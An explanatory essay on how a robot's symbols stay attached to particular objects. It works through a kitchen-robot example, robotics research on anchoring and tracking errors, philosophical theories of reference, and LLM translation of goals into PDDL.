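A percept matches the description stored with M7 if its values fit the predicates in that description. When the program finds a match, it creates an anchor, which contains the name, the latest percept and a signature. The signature is the program's best current estimate of the object's measurable properties, including its position. The program keeps the signature in memory after the object leaves the camera's view.

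Suppose that on Monday Ben holds a mug up to the camera and says, "This is Ann's mug." The program creates M7 with the description "blue mug" and looks for a percept that fits, an operation called Find. Only one percept fits, so M7 gets its anchor. The program also stores the fact that Ann owns M7, which g can't check.

If Ben had waved at the counter instead, both blue mugs would have matched. Whether that matters depends on the command. In *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001) extended their theory to indefinite references, such as "a blue mug", which either mug would satisfy. They also allowed partial matches, so a mug with its handle turned away could still be a candidate. But "Ann's mug" refers to one particular mug, and the robot can't choose between two equally good matches. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues classify anchoring failures and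 have the robot plan how to resolve them by gathering more sensor data. They tested this approach on a mobile robot with a colour camera. The kitchen robot might drive around the counter to see whether one of the mugs has a chip on the far side of its rim.

Track extends an anchor from one camera image to the next. The program predicts where the mug should be, picks the percept that best fits the prediction and updates the signature. If the camera takes ten images a second and Ann carries her mug across the kitchen at walking pace, the mug moves about ten centimetres between images. The tracker can therefore tell the two mugs apart by position, even though they look identical.

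Reacquire is for an object that the robot has lost sight of. It differs from Find because the program can use the old signature as well as the description. Suppose the robot leaves the counter at eight o'clock to get the tray and comes back five minutes later. It predicts that a mug left on a counter will still be there, and it finds a blue mug one centimetre from the predicted position. Ben's mug is 25 centimetres away, so the program attaches M7 to the nearer one:

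```
08:00   M7   blue mug, Ann's   at (1.20, 0.40)   percept p41
08:05   M7   blue mug, Ann's   at (1.20, 0.41)   percept p92
```

### Swapping the mug for an identical one

Suppose a guest took Ann's mug into the garden during those five minutes and replaced it with another from the same set. The robot's record at 08:05 would be the same as the one above, because p92 would contain the same measurements.

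Either the owner or the position in that record is now wrong, depending on which mug M7 refers to. If M7 still refers to the mug in the garden, because Ben held that one up, the position is wrong. If it refers to the new mug, because the data now come from that one and the gripper will close on it, the owner is wrong. Perhaps nothing about the robot determines which mug M7 refers to, but Ben will get the wrong mug in any case.

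The definition of anchoring assumes, without argument, that a symbol and its sensor data can refer to different objects. It requires them to refer to the same object, so the swap is an anchoring error only if M7 still refers to the mug in the garden. Under Newell and Simon's definition of designation, M7 would refer to the new mug, just as CAT referred to the fox. Most roboticists would surely call the swap an error, so they must think M7 has a referent that its current sensor data don't determine. The operations can't detect the error because they compare only descriptions and measurements.

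More information could reveal the swap. Ann's mug might have a tea stain inside, or it might have been full of hot coffee at eight o'clock. A radio tag on the base would also work, unless the guest moved the tag. Another camera might have filmed the guest. Bonarini, Matteucci and Restelli propose an anchoring model that combines uncertain percepts from several sensors and several robots, so one robot could use what another had detected. If the program has recorded only two blue mugs in the house and the robot later detects a third in the garden, that is also a reason to doubt M7's anchor, although the program still can't tell which of the three is Ann's.

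Fields (2016), in *Building the Observer into the System*, argues that no amount of such information is enough. He treats an observer as something that exchanges finite strings of bits with the world and has only a finite record of them. He argues that nobody can use such a record to single out one bounded object. People seem to do so only because they assume in advance that the world consists of separate objects that they can observe independently. He is right that such information can't provide certainty, since a sufficiently careful guest could copy the stain as well, but in most kitchens a chip in the rim would be enough to identify the object. His argument also applies equally to Ben, so it can't show that a robot's symbols are worse than a person's thoughts at referring to one particular object.

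### Correcting anchoring errors in a Soar robot

Swaps by careful guests are rare, but ordinary tracking errors are common. Mininger and Laird (2019), in *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, list five kinds, to which examples from the kitchen are easy to add:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor | An anchor exists for an object that doesn't | A reflection in the oven door |
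| Missing anchor | A known object has no anchor | The gripper hides the mug |
| Misidentified anchor | A known object gets a new anchor | The mug reappears as M12 |
| Merged anchor | Several objects share an anchor | Two mugs that touch |
| Fragmented anchor | One object has several anchors | The handle counts as a separate object |

In many robots, separate software does the anchoring and sends only the resulting symbols to the planner. The planner then can't distinguish between the mug labeled M7 disappearing just as a new mug appeared and the tracker giving the same mug a new label. The planner may also have information that the tracker lacks, such as that the arm has just moved the mug.

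Mininger and Laird's solution was to keep two sets of anchors. The tracker maintains one set from the camera, and the Soar program maintains the other, which it uses for planning. Rules constantly compare the two sets, and when the sets differ, the program uses the geometry in Soar's spatial-visual system to work out why. It accepts a new object only if the object is still there after one second, which filters out most flickers. When an object disappears, the program keeps its anchor if something blocks more than 20 percent of the object from the camera. If a new object overlaps the place of a missing one by more than half and no properties conflict, the program has the tracker restore the old name.

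These rules rest on general assumptions about objects, such as that they don't vanish, jump from place to place or share the same space. The program makes exceptions where it has more specific information. It allows a milk carton to be inside a refrigerator because its records list refrigerators as containers. While the arm is moving, the program ignores camera data about the scene and treats the object in the gripper as moving with the gripper. After the arm puts the object down, the program gives the tracker the object's expected position. If the arm drops something and the robot can't find it, the robot asks a person, who can put the object back on the table and say what it is.

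To test the method, Mininger and Laird gave a robotic arm six foam blocks and asked it to find a particular one, such as the heaviest, and put it on a goal area. The arm measured a block's simulated weight by placing the block on a "scale" area of the table, and the program stored the result with the block's symbol. If the program lost track of a block, the arm had to weigh it again. After the first request, the arm made five random moves and then received the same request again. A robot that had kept all its anchors needed only one move, and the researchers counted more than thirty moves as a failure.

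They compared four versions of the program under four conditions, with four runs for each combination. The version that relied on the tracker alone always failed, even when every block had its own place and none hid another, because the tracker lost a block whenever the arm moved it. Giving the tracker information about the arm's movements was enough for success in that easiest condition, but not when the blocks were stacked. A version that could also reason about hidden objects completed the task in every condition, though with more difficulty when the camera showed only one stack at a time or merged blocks of the same colour. The full version did well in every condition and needed less processing time per arm movement than the simplest version (331 milliseconds against 410).

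This is good evidence that knowledge about actions and objects helps keep symbols attached. But the experiment was small, and it counted moves instead of anchoring errors because it is hard to establish independently which anchor belongs to which block. The tracker was also simple, matching each object to the earlier object closest to it in position and size. Mininger and Laird expected a better tracker to make fewer errors, but thought its assumptions would still fail sometimes.

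The camera in this experiment can't detect a block's weight, just as it can't detect who owns a mug. The system therefore assigns either property to the right object only as long as the symbol stays attached to that object. The arm can weigh a block again, however, while it has no way to check ownership.

The Soar program would not detect the guest's swap. Its rules react when an object seems to have moved more than two centimetres, changed noticeably in size or acquired different visible properties, and the swap produces none of these changes. Had the guest put the new mug three centimetres to the left, the program would have recorded that Ann's mug had moved. Mininger and Laird say that the program also can't detect when the tracker has exchanged the names of two objects. If the tracker confuses Ann's mug with Ben's, each name still has one mug, which is consistent with the program's assumption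 that objects persist.

### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me

Philip Agre thought that keeping track of objects' identities was usually a hindrance, and that objective identity was too hard to establish for a theory of representation to depend on it. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) proposed deictic representation, named after the linguistic term for words such as "this" and "here". In deictic representation, an agent represents a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing.

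The idea comes to life in Pengi, a program that Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, designed to act without planning ahead or maintaining an explicit model of the world. It plays the video game Pengo, in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and the penguin can kill them by kicking blocks at them. *Situated Activity*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts two ways of describing the game. A conventional program might store:

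```
(isa block-213 block)
(next-to block-213 bee-23)
```

Pengi instead has entities such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me". A rule to run away when a bee is chasing the penguin needs no variable for the bee. In a conventional program, a rule with variables for three objects might have to consider up to 8,000 combinations in a maze with twenty objects. Pengi only has to check whether something is chasing the penguin. If one bee gives up and another takes over, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" then stands for the second bee, and the program doesn't have to record the change.

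Agre's objection went beyond efficiency. In the working paper *Writing and Representation*, Agre (1988) rejected the idea that a representation has content regardless of who uses it and where. He modeled representations on written instructions such as "Turn left at the next corner", which you can use to find your way only if you are already on the route.

The kitchen robot could use deictic representation for part of its task. Once it has gripped a mug, the robot can refer to it as "the mug I'm holding" without tracking it or knowing whose it is. Even if the gripper hides the mug from the camera, the pressure sensor detects that it's still there. But if the robot puts the mug down next to Ben's to open a door, the phrase no longer applies to either mug, and the robot needs another way to pick out the one it was carrying.

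Pengo never requires an agent to keep a symbol attached to one particular object. The penguin should flee from any bee that chases it, so the bees are interchangeable, whereas Ben asked for Ann's mug and would not accept an identical one. Vera and Simon also point out that everything in the game is visible on the screen, and they doubt that such a task is complex enough to show that an agent can manage without planning. Agre allowed that agents might use other representations, including natural language with its socially organised notions of identity. Ben's command depends on one of those notions, ownership.

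### Whether Pengi has symbols

Agre and David Chapman denied that Pengi uses symbols in the traditional sense. As Vera and Simon report it, their argument was that Pengi has no variables that it binds to constants in the world. Vera and Simon reply that, by the same argument, "that bee", "this" and "she" would not be symbols, which would be a surprising conclusion about ordinary English. They consider "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" a symbol that denotes any bee chasing the player.

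They compare it with a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One version of the program checks the pegs before every move and uses descriptions such as "the largest disk not yet on the goal peg". This version can carry on if somebody rearranges the disks, even though it consists entirely of symbolic rules. They also mention a Soar program that plays Super Mario Bros. 3 and has an attribute for the closest enemy, whose value changes during the game.

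William Clancey (1993), replying to Vera and Simon in the same journal, argued that they made a category error by assuming that structures in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people make and use, such as words and maps. This objection has some force against a theory of the brain but less against a description of Pengi, because Pengi's designers did give it internal states that correspond to bees and blocks.

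Vera and Simon are right that a symbol needn't stand for the same object every time. But their broad definition of a symbol makes this rather easy to show, and it doesn't refute Agre's more interesting claim that an agent can often act well without representing which individual it is dealing with. "The-bee-that-is-chasing-me" can pick out one bee now and another a second later, whether or not we call it a symbol. But M7 must keep standing for the same mug, or Ben's goal will change without anyone having changed it.

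### Knowing which mug it is

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Robert Moore developed a logic of knowledge and action that seems to require more of the robot than Agre would. His best-known example is a safe. To open it by dialling its combination, you have to know what the combination is, and it isn't enough to know that whatever the combination is would open the safe. The difference shows in the order of two logical operators, here applied to the mug:

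```
Know(robot, ∃x Anns-mug(x))     the robot knows that Ann has a mug
∃x Know(robot, Anns-mug(x))     there is a mug that it knows to be hers
```

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x such that". The second line is true only if the same mug is Ann's in every situation compatible with what the robot knows. If the robot knows only that one of the two blue mugs is hers, the first line is true and the second is false. By Moore's standard, the robot can't yet carry out Ben's command, although it may be able to plan to find out which mug is hers, for instance by asking him.

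It is less clear what counts as knowing which thing something is. A name isn't enough, since a robot that knows M7 is Ann's mug but has lost the anchor for M7 can't move its arm towards it. Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque argued in 1995 that an agent can sometimes act on a thing without knowing which thing it is, as long as it knows where the thing is relative to itself. Their logic includes terms for the agent itself and for the present moment, so it can express knowledge such as "there is a mug half a metre in front of me now". A robot with that knowledge can pick up the mug without knowing which mug it is. If the robot knows only the mug's position on a map, it must first work out its own position on the map.

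This is a good correction to Moore for controlling the gripper. After the guest's swap, the robot knows where the mug on the counter is and can pick it up. But knowing the mug's relative position doesn't establish whether it is Ann's, so Moore's requirement still applies to choosing the object that will satisfy Ben. The robot no longer meets that requirement, because it can't know that the mug on the counter is Ann's when it isn't. The program still fetches the mug because its rules depend only on the stored entry.

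The robot could reduce the risk by recording when the camera lost sight of the mug. When it returned, it could hold up the mug it found and ask, "Is this Ann's?" The deictic "this" picks out the mug, and Ben could tell the robot whether it belongs to Ann, which the sensors can't detect. But if Ben didn't see the guest either, he will probably say yes even if the mug isn't Ann's.

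## Which of many candidate objects a symbol refers to

After the guest swapped the mugs, M7 could refer to the mug in the garden or the one on the counter. There are many other candidates, including the light from the mug, the camera image and the numbers on the input link, which all helped produce the robot's record. Theories of reference try to explain which of these a symbol refers to. Some are based only on how symbols relate to one another, while others are based on what causes a symbol or what it is for.

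### Blocks that could be numbers

In the *Naive Physics Manifesto* of 1978, the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing down, in logic, everything people ordinarily know about the physical world. Researchers at the time often made do with a few axioms about toy blocks. Hayes pointed out that such a small set of axioms is also true of things its author never had in mind. For example, someone might write:

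```
1. Nothing is above itself.
2. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.
3. If x is on y, then x is above y.
4. Every block is on something, and the table is not on anything.
```

These axioms describe a stack of blocks on a table. They are equally true of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, if "the table" stands for 0, every other number is a block, "on" means "one more than" and "above" means "greater than". For example, 3 is on 2 and above 0. A program that contained only these axioms would draw the same conclusions whether its symbols referred to blocks or to numbers.

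Hayes's remedy was a much larger theory with many connections between its concepts. A single added axiom that at least two blocks are on the table rules out the numbers, because only 1 is one more than 0. Thousands of axioms about weight, shape, falling and spilling would rule out far more interpretations.

### Exchanging three objects

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that no number of axioms could reduce the possible interpretations to one. A kitchen that contains only Ann's mug, Ben's mug and the tray is enough to follow his argument. Ann's mug is on the tray. The program calls Ben's mug M9 and has two predicates, "mug" and "on".

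| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| M7 | Ann's mug | Ben's mug |
| M9 | Ben's mug | the tray |
| T1 | the tray | Ann's mug |
| "mug" applies to | Ann's mug; Ben's mug | Ben's mug; the tray |
| "on" applies to | the pair (Ann's mug, the tray) | the pair (Ben's mug, Ann's mug) |

The last column comes from the middle one by replacing Ann's mug with Ben's, Ben's mug with the tray, and the tray with Ann's mug wherever they occur. The interpretations disagree about every symbol, but they agree about which sentences are true:

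| Sentence | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| mug(M7) | Ann's mug: true | Ben's mug: true |
| mug(M9) | Ben's mug: true | the tray: true |
| mug(T1) | the tray: false | Ann's mug: false |
| on(M7, T1) | Ann's mug, the tray: true | Ben's mug, Ann's mug: true |
| on(M9, T1) | Ben's mug, the tray: false | the tray, Ann's mug: false |

Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" also keep their truth values, because those depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Every mug is on something" is false under the intended interpretation because Ben's mug isn't on anything, and false under the permuted one because the tray isn't the first member of any pair. The same replacement works for any number of objects and predicates, so a theory as large as Hayes wanted would still have permuted interpretations.

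Moving Ann's mug doesn't help us tell the two interpretations apart, because we can define the permuted "on" to hold between Ben's mug and Ann's mug exactly when Ann's mug is on the tray. If Ann picks up her mug, on(M7, T1) becomes false under both interpretations.

David Lewis argued in 1984 that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones when usage leaves the choice open. The permuted "on" is a very strange relation, so this may well exclude it. But Ann's mug, Ben's mug and the camera image are all ordinary things, so naturalness doesn't help much in choosing among them.

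Another objection is that M7 stands for Ann's mug because that mug caused the robot to create M7. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and the word "caused" in that sentence can also have a permuted interpretation. His critics replied that the causal connection itself fixes the referent, whether or not anyone describes it. They seem to be right about the robot, because the light that reached its camera came from a particular mug, regardless of what anyone writes about M7.

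### Information that can't be wrong

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein developed situated automata theory, which describes the information a machine's states carry about its surroundings. A state carries the information that p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in that state. This definition doesn't require anyone to interpret the state, and the state needn't contain symbols, so it could be the voltage on a single wire.

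Suppose the robot has on(M7, T1) in memory. If it could get into that state only when Ann's mug was on the tray, the state would carry the information that Ann's mug is there. But the tracker can confuse the two mugs, so the state carries only the information that one of them is on the tray. If someone could also play an old recording to the camera software, the state would carry no information about the tray, only the information that the software received images of a certain kind.

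By definition, the state is never wrong in any of these cases. A state carries the information that p only if p is true in every situation in which the robot is in that state. If the robot is in that state now, the present situation is one of those situations, so p is true now. Whenever a mistake seems possible, the state's content under the definition is a weaker claim that is true.

This was not a defect for Rosenschein's purpose, which was to help engineers prove that a robot's circuits respond correctly to its environment. An engineer can specify which situations are possible and leave out recordings and confused trackers. Her proof then holds as long as her assumptions are true. When the guest swaps the mugs, one of those assumptions is false, so the proof no longer applies. But Ben wants to say that the robot's record is wrong, whereas under the theory, the mistake is the engineer's.

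### How far back along the chain

The definition also leaves the problem of distance unsolved. The mug reflects light, the light forms an image on the camera's sensor, and software turns the image into coordinates that the program stores with M7. In normal conditions, the robot's state carries information about all of these. Nudging the mug changes the light, the image and the coordinates, so the nudging experiment can't show that M7 stands for the mug rather than something nearer to the program.

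Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with frogs. A frog flicks out its tongue when a small dark thing moves past, and it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. The signal from its eye might be about flies, small dark things or a pattern of light on the retina. When the frog sees a pellet, the signal is wrong if it is about flies but correct if it is about the pattern of light. In general, the nearer a symbol's referent is to the symbol in the causal chain, the harder it is for the symbol to be wrong.

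Some nearer referents are unhelpful. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. One could say that the output of these circuits refers to symmetry on the retina. Valentino Braitenberg reasoned that, before there were buildings, the thing in nature that looked symmetrical in this way was another animal facing the viewer. He suggested that the signal therefore means, roughly, that someone is looking at you. This explains why a fish would prepare to flee when the signal occurs, which the retinal description doesn't.

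### Dretske and the learning period

The philosopher Fred Dretske based his account of meaning on a notion of information much like Rosenschein's, and then tried to allow for error. If a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ring doesn't indicate that somebody is pressing the button, even though it is supposed to. Dretske therefore had to explain what a signal is supposed to indicate. People's intentions determine this for a doorbell, but for minds he wanted an answer that didn't depend on anyone else's intentions.

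He proposed that learning provides it. While a creature learns, repeated experience gives one of its internal states the function of indicating a certain kind of thing. If the state later occurs without that thing, it is mistaken. The robot's mug detector would acquire its function during training and would be wrong if it later responded to a sugar bowl.

Learning also suggests an answer to the problem of distance. A robot may learn to detect a mug from many angles, in different light, and by the pressure on its gripper, and it may learn new ways later. No fixed list of images and pressures then covers everything that can produce the state, and the mug is what these causes have in common.

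Fodor objected that the learning period has no clear end after which mistakes count. Any cutoff seems arbitrary, and a robot that keeps learning would never reach it. He also objected that a sugar bowl would have set off the detector during training if anyone had shown it one. So the detector was arguably responding to mugs or sugar bowls from the start, even though its training happened to include only mugs.

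The account also implies that nothing innate can have this kind of meaning. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate concepts. Dennett replied that if trial and error can give a state its meaning within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

Dretske thought an artefact could not have original intentionality when it left the factory but could acquire it by learning. So a robot might use "mug" with intrinsic reference if it had learned to recognise mugs, but not if its installer had typed in the word. The kitchen robot learned from Ben's corrections, though, so its reference may still derive partly from his.

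### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory of error that didn't appeal to learning periods or purposes. His theory starts from the idea that symbols carry information about horses if horses cause those symbols and would also cause them in suitable hypothetical circumstances (Bilgrami 1998, *Reference and Naturalism*). Fodor then needed a way to exclude the other things that cause the same symbols.

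In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam describes and criticises Fodor's solution. Cats cause people to say "cat", but so do pictures of cats, plastic cats and meows. Fodor held that these other causes depend on the first one. If cats didn't cause people to say "cat", pictures of cats wouldn't either, presumably because the word would mean something else. But if the pictures didn't, cats still would. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and held that it makes the word refer to cats.

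To apply the theory to the robot's confusion of mugs with sugar bowls, we have to know which changes to its detector are relevant. The theory seems to give the right result if we consider an improvement that makes the detector ignore bowls and still find mugs, since its response to mugs then doesn't depend on its response to bowls. But an engineer could also change the detector so that it ignored mugs and still found bowls.

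Putnam's example of soldiers makes the same difficulty harder to avoid. Both soldiers and people who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". Successful pretenders will go on doing so as long as the word keeps its meaning. Putnam therefore thinks that if pretenders didn't have this effect, the most likely reason would be that the word meant something else. In that case soldiers wouldn't have the effect either, so each effect depends on the other. Fodor could imagine people who always recognise a pretender, but they would be very different from us.

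Putnam also questions Fodor's use of the word "cause". Past speakers of English contribute to every present use of "cat", since nobody would use the word without them. If they hadn't contributed, cats wouldn't cause people to say "cat". But if "cat" meant something else, past speakers would still have contributed to its use. This dependence is asymmetric, but it would make past speakers of English the referent of "cat". In the robot, the same reasoning would make the camera software the referent.

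Fodor can exclude past speakers and software by using "cause" in its everyday sense. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, people say that the valve caused the explosion, even though the explosion also required the vessel to have no other holes. Putnam argues that this everyday sense depends on what people are interested in and what they take for granted. People must already be able to think about something to be interested in it, so Fodor would be using reference to explain reference. This is a serious objection to Fodor's aim of reducing reference to something else, but it matters less to an engineer, who can rely on their own interests without having to explain them.

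The camera image is a more worrying candidate for what the symbol refers to. The mug can cause the robot to produce a symbol only through an image, but an old recording can supply the image without the mug. The symbol therefore seems to depend on the mug only because it depends on the image. Fodor answered that no particular image is necessary, because there are endlessly many views of a mug and a person could also recognise it in other ways. This answer works better for people than for a robot whose only contact with mugs is through one camera, because the camera can produce only a finite, though enormous, number of different images.

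Even if Fodor's theory assigned the right referents, the referents alone wouldn't explain everything a program does. Bilgrami discusses Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris believing that "Londres" is pretty, moves to an ugly part of London and concludes that "London" isn't, without realising that they are the same city. The kitchen robot would be in a similar position if the tracker gave Ann's mug a second entry, M12. It might then search the house for M7 while holding the same mug, listed as M12. Fodor explained such cases by the difference between the two names. Bilgrami objects that the same confusion can occur with a single name, and that one would then have to work out how many mental symbols a person has from the inferences he makes. This objection has little force against Soar, because a programmer can print the identifiers and count them.

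A more basic problem is that Fodor's theory is about words for kinds, while M7 names a single mug. Putnam notes that the theory explains what "cat" refers to in general, but not what somebody refers to with it on one occasion. An identical mug would cause the same entries in the same way. Kripke's account of names fits M7 better, because it traces a name back to the occasion when someone first gave it to an object. M7's history starts on Monday, when Ben held up Ann's mug, so after the swap M7 would still refer to the mug in the garden.

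But the program also has to pass M7 correctly from one percept to the next, and it passed M7 to the new mug. We can call that a break in the chain only if we assume that the tracker had a function and failed to perform it.

### What the arm needs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases reference on such jobs. In her theory, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why there are more hearts. On her account, a signal represents what the world must be like for whatever uses the signal to perform its own function in the normal way.

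The frog's signal guides its tongue, which exists because it brought food to the frog's ancestors. The tongue therefore needs food to do its job, and a pattern of light on the retina isn't enough. Similarly, the robot's M7 guides the arm, whose job is to move mugs, and the arm can't do that with only an image. This is the most direct answer to the problem of distance because it starts from how the symbol is used, not from what causes it.

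It also applies to M7, although the robot created it only on Monday and no earlier tokens of it existed to have a function. Millikan compares such cases to a chameleon's skin. A chameleon may produce a pattern of colours that no chameleon has produced before, but the pattern still has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. Similarly, the tracker has the general function of keeping each token attached to the object for which the program created it, and M7 gets its particular function from that.

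Fodor thought that functions couldn't determine which candidate a signal refers to. Dennett reports his argument that we can say the frog's detector evolved to respond to flies or to small black things, and that "Darwin doesn't care" which. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small black things were usually flies. Millikan can answer that the frogs survived because the things they ate were nutritious, not because they were black. This answer rules out the retina as a candidate, but it doesn't settle whether the signal is about flies or about food in general.

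Dennett accepts that content can be indeterminate and doesn't see this as an objection. We can weigh a detector's benefits and drawbacks and find good reasons to say that it detects flies. Someone could still insist that the frog has only ever cared about its own retina, but there is no good reason to.

### A coin machine in Panama

Engineers, not natural selection, chose the robot's tracking software. Dennett uses a soft-drink machine to ask whether the function of such a device belongs to the device or to the people who use it. The machine is made in the United States and accepts quarters. A coin of the right weight, size and material puts it into a state Dennett calls Q. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and this is a mistake only because the people who build and own the machine want quarters.

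Someone then moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, and standard machines couldn't tell quarters from quarter-balboas dated between 1966 and 1984. The machine goes into the same physical state as before, but it should now accept quarter-balboas, and an American quarter now counts as one of the worthless discs.

Since nothing inside the machine has changed, its construction can't determine its function. Its history doesn't simply settle the matter either, even if it has a counter that still shows the total from ten years of American service. Dennett, following Millikan, thinks the meaning of the machine's first acceptance of a Panamanian coin depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by accident,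 the first acceptance means nothing, and the machine gets its new function when someone notices it is useful.

The kitchen robot's function could change in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben sell it to a café, where the owner wants blue mugs on trays and doesn't care which ones. If a customer replaces a mug with an identical one, the tracker will again pass a token from the old mug to the new one. That was an error in Ben's kitchen, but in the café the robot has done everything the owner uses it for, even though its program is the same.

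When Dennett first raised the coin machine, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett then asked his opponents to imagine a much more capable artefact, a robot that a person builds to protect her capsule while she hibernates until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, negotiate with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may go against its owner's interests. Fodor and Searle would have to say that its intentionality is still derived. But Dennett argues that evolution built people in a similar way, as machines for preserving genes, so human intentionality is derived too.

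Nanay (2006) observes that the standard way to defend computers is to argue that their intentionality isn't derived at all, and that this strategy has become more promising as AI systems have acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines. Dennett instead argues that human intentionality is derived too, and concludes that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean.

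Many people find this hard to accept because they seem to know directly what they mean, but that feeling may be poor evidence. Sloman and McDermott, in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?*, list how humans assign meanings to symbols and how they think they do as separate questions. Still, Dennett's comparison has a weak point, because the coin machine gets its purpose from people who want quarters, while genes, as he admits, want nothing. Human thoughts may be somewhat indeterminate because of evolution without deriving their reference from anyone.

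For Ben's practical purposes, his robot's function depends partly on him and Ann. He can't make fetching mugs the function of a coin machine just by announcing it, because somebody has to select the device for something it can actually do. Once somebody has done so, the users' purposes provide the standard that Rosenschein's definition lacked.

### Sloman on structure with few links

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks this attention to causes is excessive. In his slides *Getting meaning off the ground* (2008), he rejects the view that people can acquire simple concepts, such as red or sweet, only by experiencing examples. He agrees with Kant that nobody can have experiences without already having concepts. Sloman thinks the structural relations among a set of concepts determine much of their meaning, and links to the senses only reduce the remaining ambiguity. He calls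 this symbol tethering, in contrast to Harnad's grounding.

The three-object kitchen shows how much a few links can do. Suppose that the camera ties T1 to the tray and that Soar's spatial-visual system ties "on" to the real relation, but that nothing else has a link. The program's sentences fix the rest:

- on(M7, T1) is true, and only Ann's mug is on the tray, so M7 is Ann's mug.
- on(M9, T1) is false, so M9 isn't Ann's mug.
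- mug(M9) is true and mug(T1) is false, so M9 isn't the tray. Only Ben's mug is left.
- "Mug" must then apply to the two mugs and not to the tray.

Two links have removed every unintended interpretation. A real kitchen would need more links, but probably far fewer than one per symbol. Structure also explains how people can refer to things that have never affected them, such as the tallest tree on an island nobody has visited.

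This is a good reply to anyone who demands a separate causal link for every token. Its weakness is that it finds referents by assuming that the sentences are true. If the robot has put Ben's mug on the tray and recorded on(M7, T1), the same reasoning makes M7 refer to Ben's mug, so the record no longer counts as an error. A link between M7 and the mug Ben held up on Monday would prevent this, but then the link would determine what M7 refers to, which Sloman wanted structure to do.

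Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, makes the broader claim that suitably programmed computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand. His argument does not settle which mug M7 refers to. He holds that even computers without AI programs have a significant part of what human understanding involves, but he denies that a filing cabinet understands anything, though it also contains information. He considers the remaining argument about whether machines "really" understand to be a matter of definition, apart from an ethical question.

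### A goal about the mug or about its image

Suppose someone holds a photograph of Ann's mug on the tray in front of the robot's camera, and the program records on(M7, T1). If the goal is about the mug, the robot has failed. If the goal is about the image, the robot has succeeded, and an agent that can interfere with its own camera has an easy way to achieve it. The theories give different verdicts:

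| Account | What the goal is about | Does the photograph achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structure alone | Nothing in particular | No definite answer |
| Rosenschein's information | The image, if photographs are among the possible situations | Yes |
| Dretske's learning | The mug, if the robot learned to detect it in open-ended ways | No |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | The mug or the image, depending on how many routes lead from the mug to the symbol | Disputed |
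| Millikan's functions | The mug, because the arm needs it to do its job | No |
| Dennett's view of artefacts | The mug, as long as people use the robot to fetch mugs | No |
| Sloman's tethering | The mug, if the links tie "on" and T1 to things in the kitchen | No |

Millikan and Dennett make the best case that the symbol refers to the mug. They count the robot's job as part of what fixes reference, so they can explain why Ben is right to call the photograph a trick. But their view also implies that a change in how people use the robot can change what its goal is about, even if its program stays the same.

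An engineer can rely less on philosophy to choose between mug and image by giving the robot another sensor. If she builds a scale into the tray and requires it to register a mug's weight, the photograph no longer produces on(M7, T1). On Dretske's and Fodor's accounts, the extra route to the symbol is also a reason to say that the goal is about something in the kitchen rather than the camera image. The scale can't tell Ann's mug from Ben's, though, because mugs from the same set weigh about the same.

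## Goals translated from ordinary language into formal symbols

In every run so far, the robot began with a formal goal in memory. But Ben spoke English, so something had to translate his sentence into on(M7, T1). Winograd and Woods used handwritten grammar rules for this step. Engineers now often use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, to translate the sentence and leave the planning to a symbolic program.

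### A language model in front of a planner

A symbolic planner takes a description of the current situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The standard language for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott, the critic of wishful mnemonics, published with colleagues in 1998. A task in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file defines the predicates and actions, and can stay the same for every task in the kitchen. It might contain this action:

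```
(:action place
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (mug ?x) (on ?x ?from) (surface ?to))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?to) (not (on ?x ?from))))
```

Question marks introduce variables. The robot can place x on a surface if x is a mug that is on something now, and the action changes what x is on. The problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal:

```
(:objects M7 M9 K1 T1 Ann Ben)
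(:init (mug M7) (owns Ann M7) (on M7 K1)
       (mug M9) (owns Ben M9) (on M9 K1)
       (surface K1) (surface T1))
(:goal (on M7 T1))
```

Here K1 is the counter and M9 is Ben's mug. The planner returns a one-step plan that moves M7 from K1 to T1.

The LLM needn't write all of this. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes how the work can be divided when testing video games. An expert writes the domain file once, software extracts the initial facts from the game, and the LLM supplies only the goal, which changes with every test. In the kitchen, the vision software and the anchoring rules would supply the objects and facts, and the LLM would write only the one-line goal.

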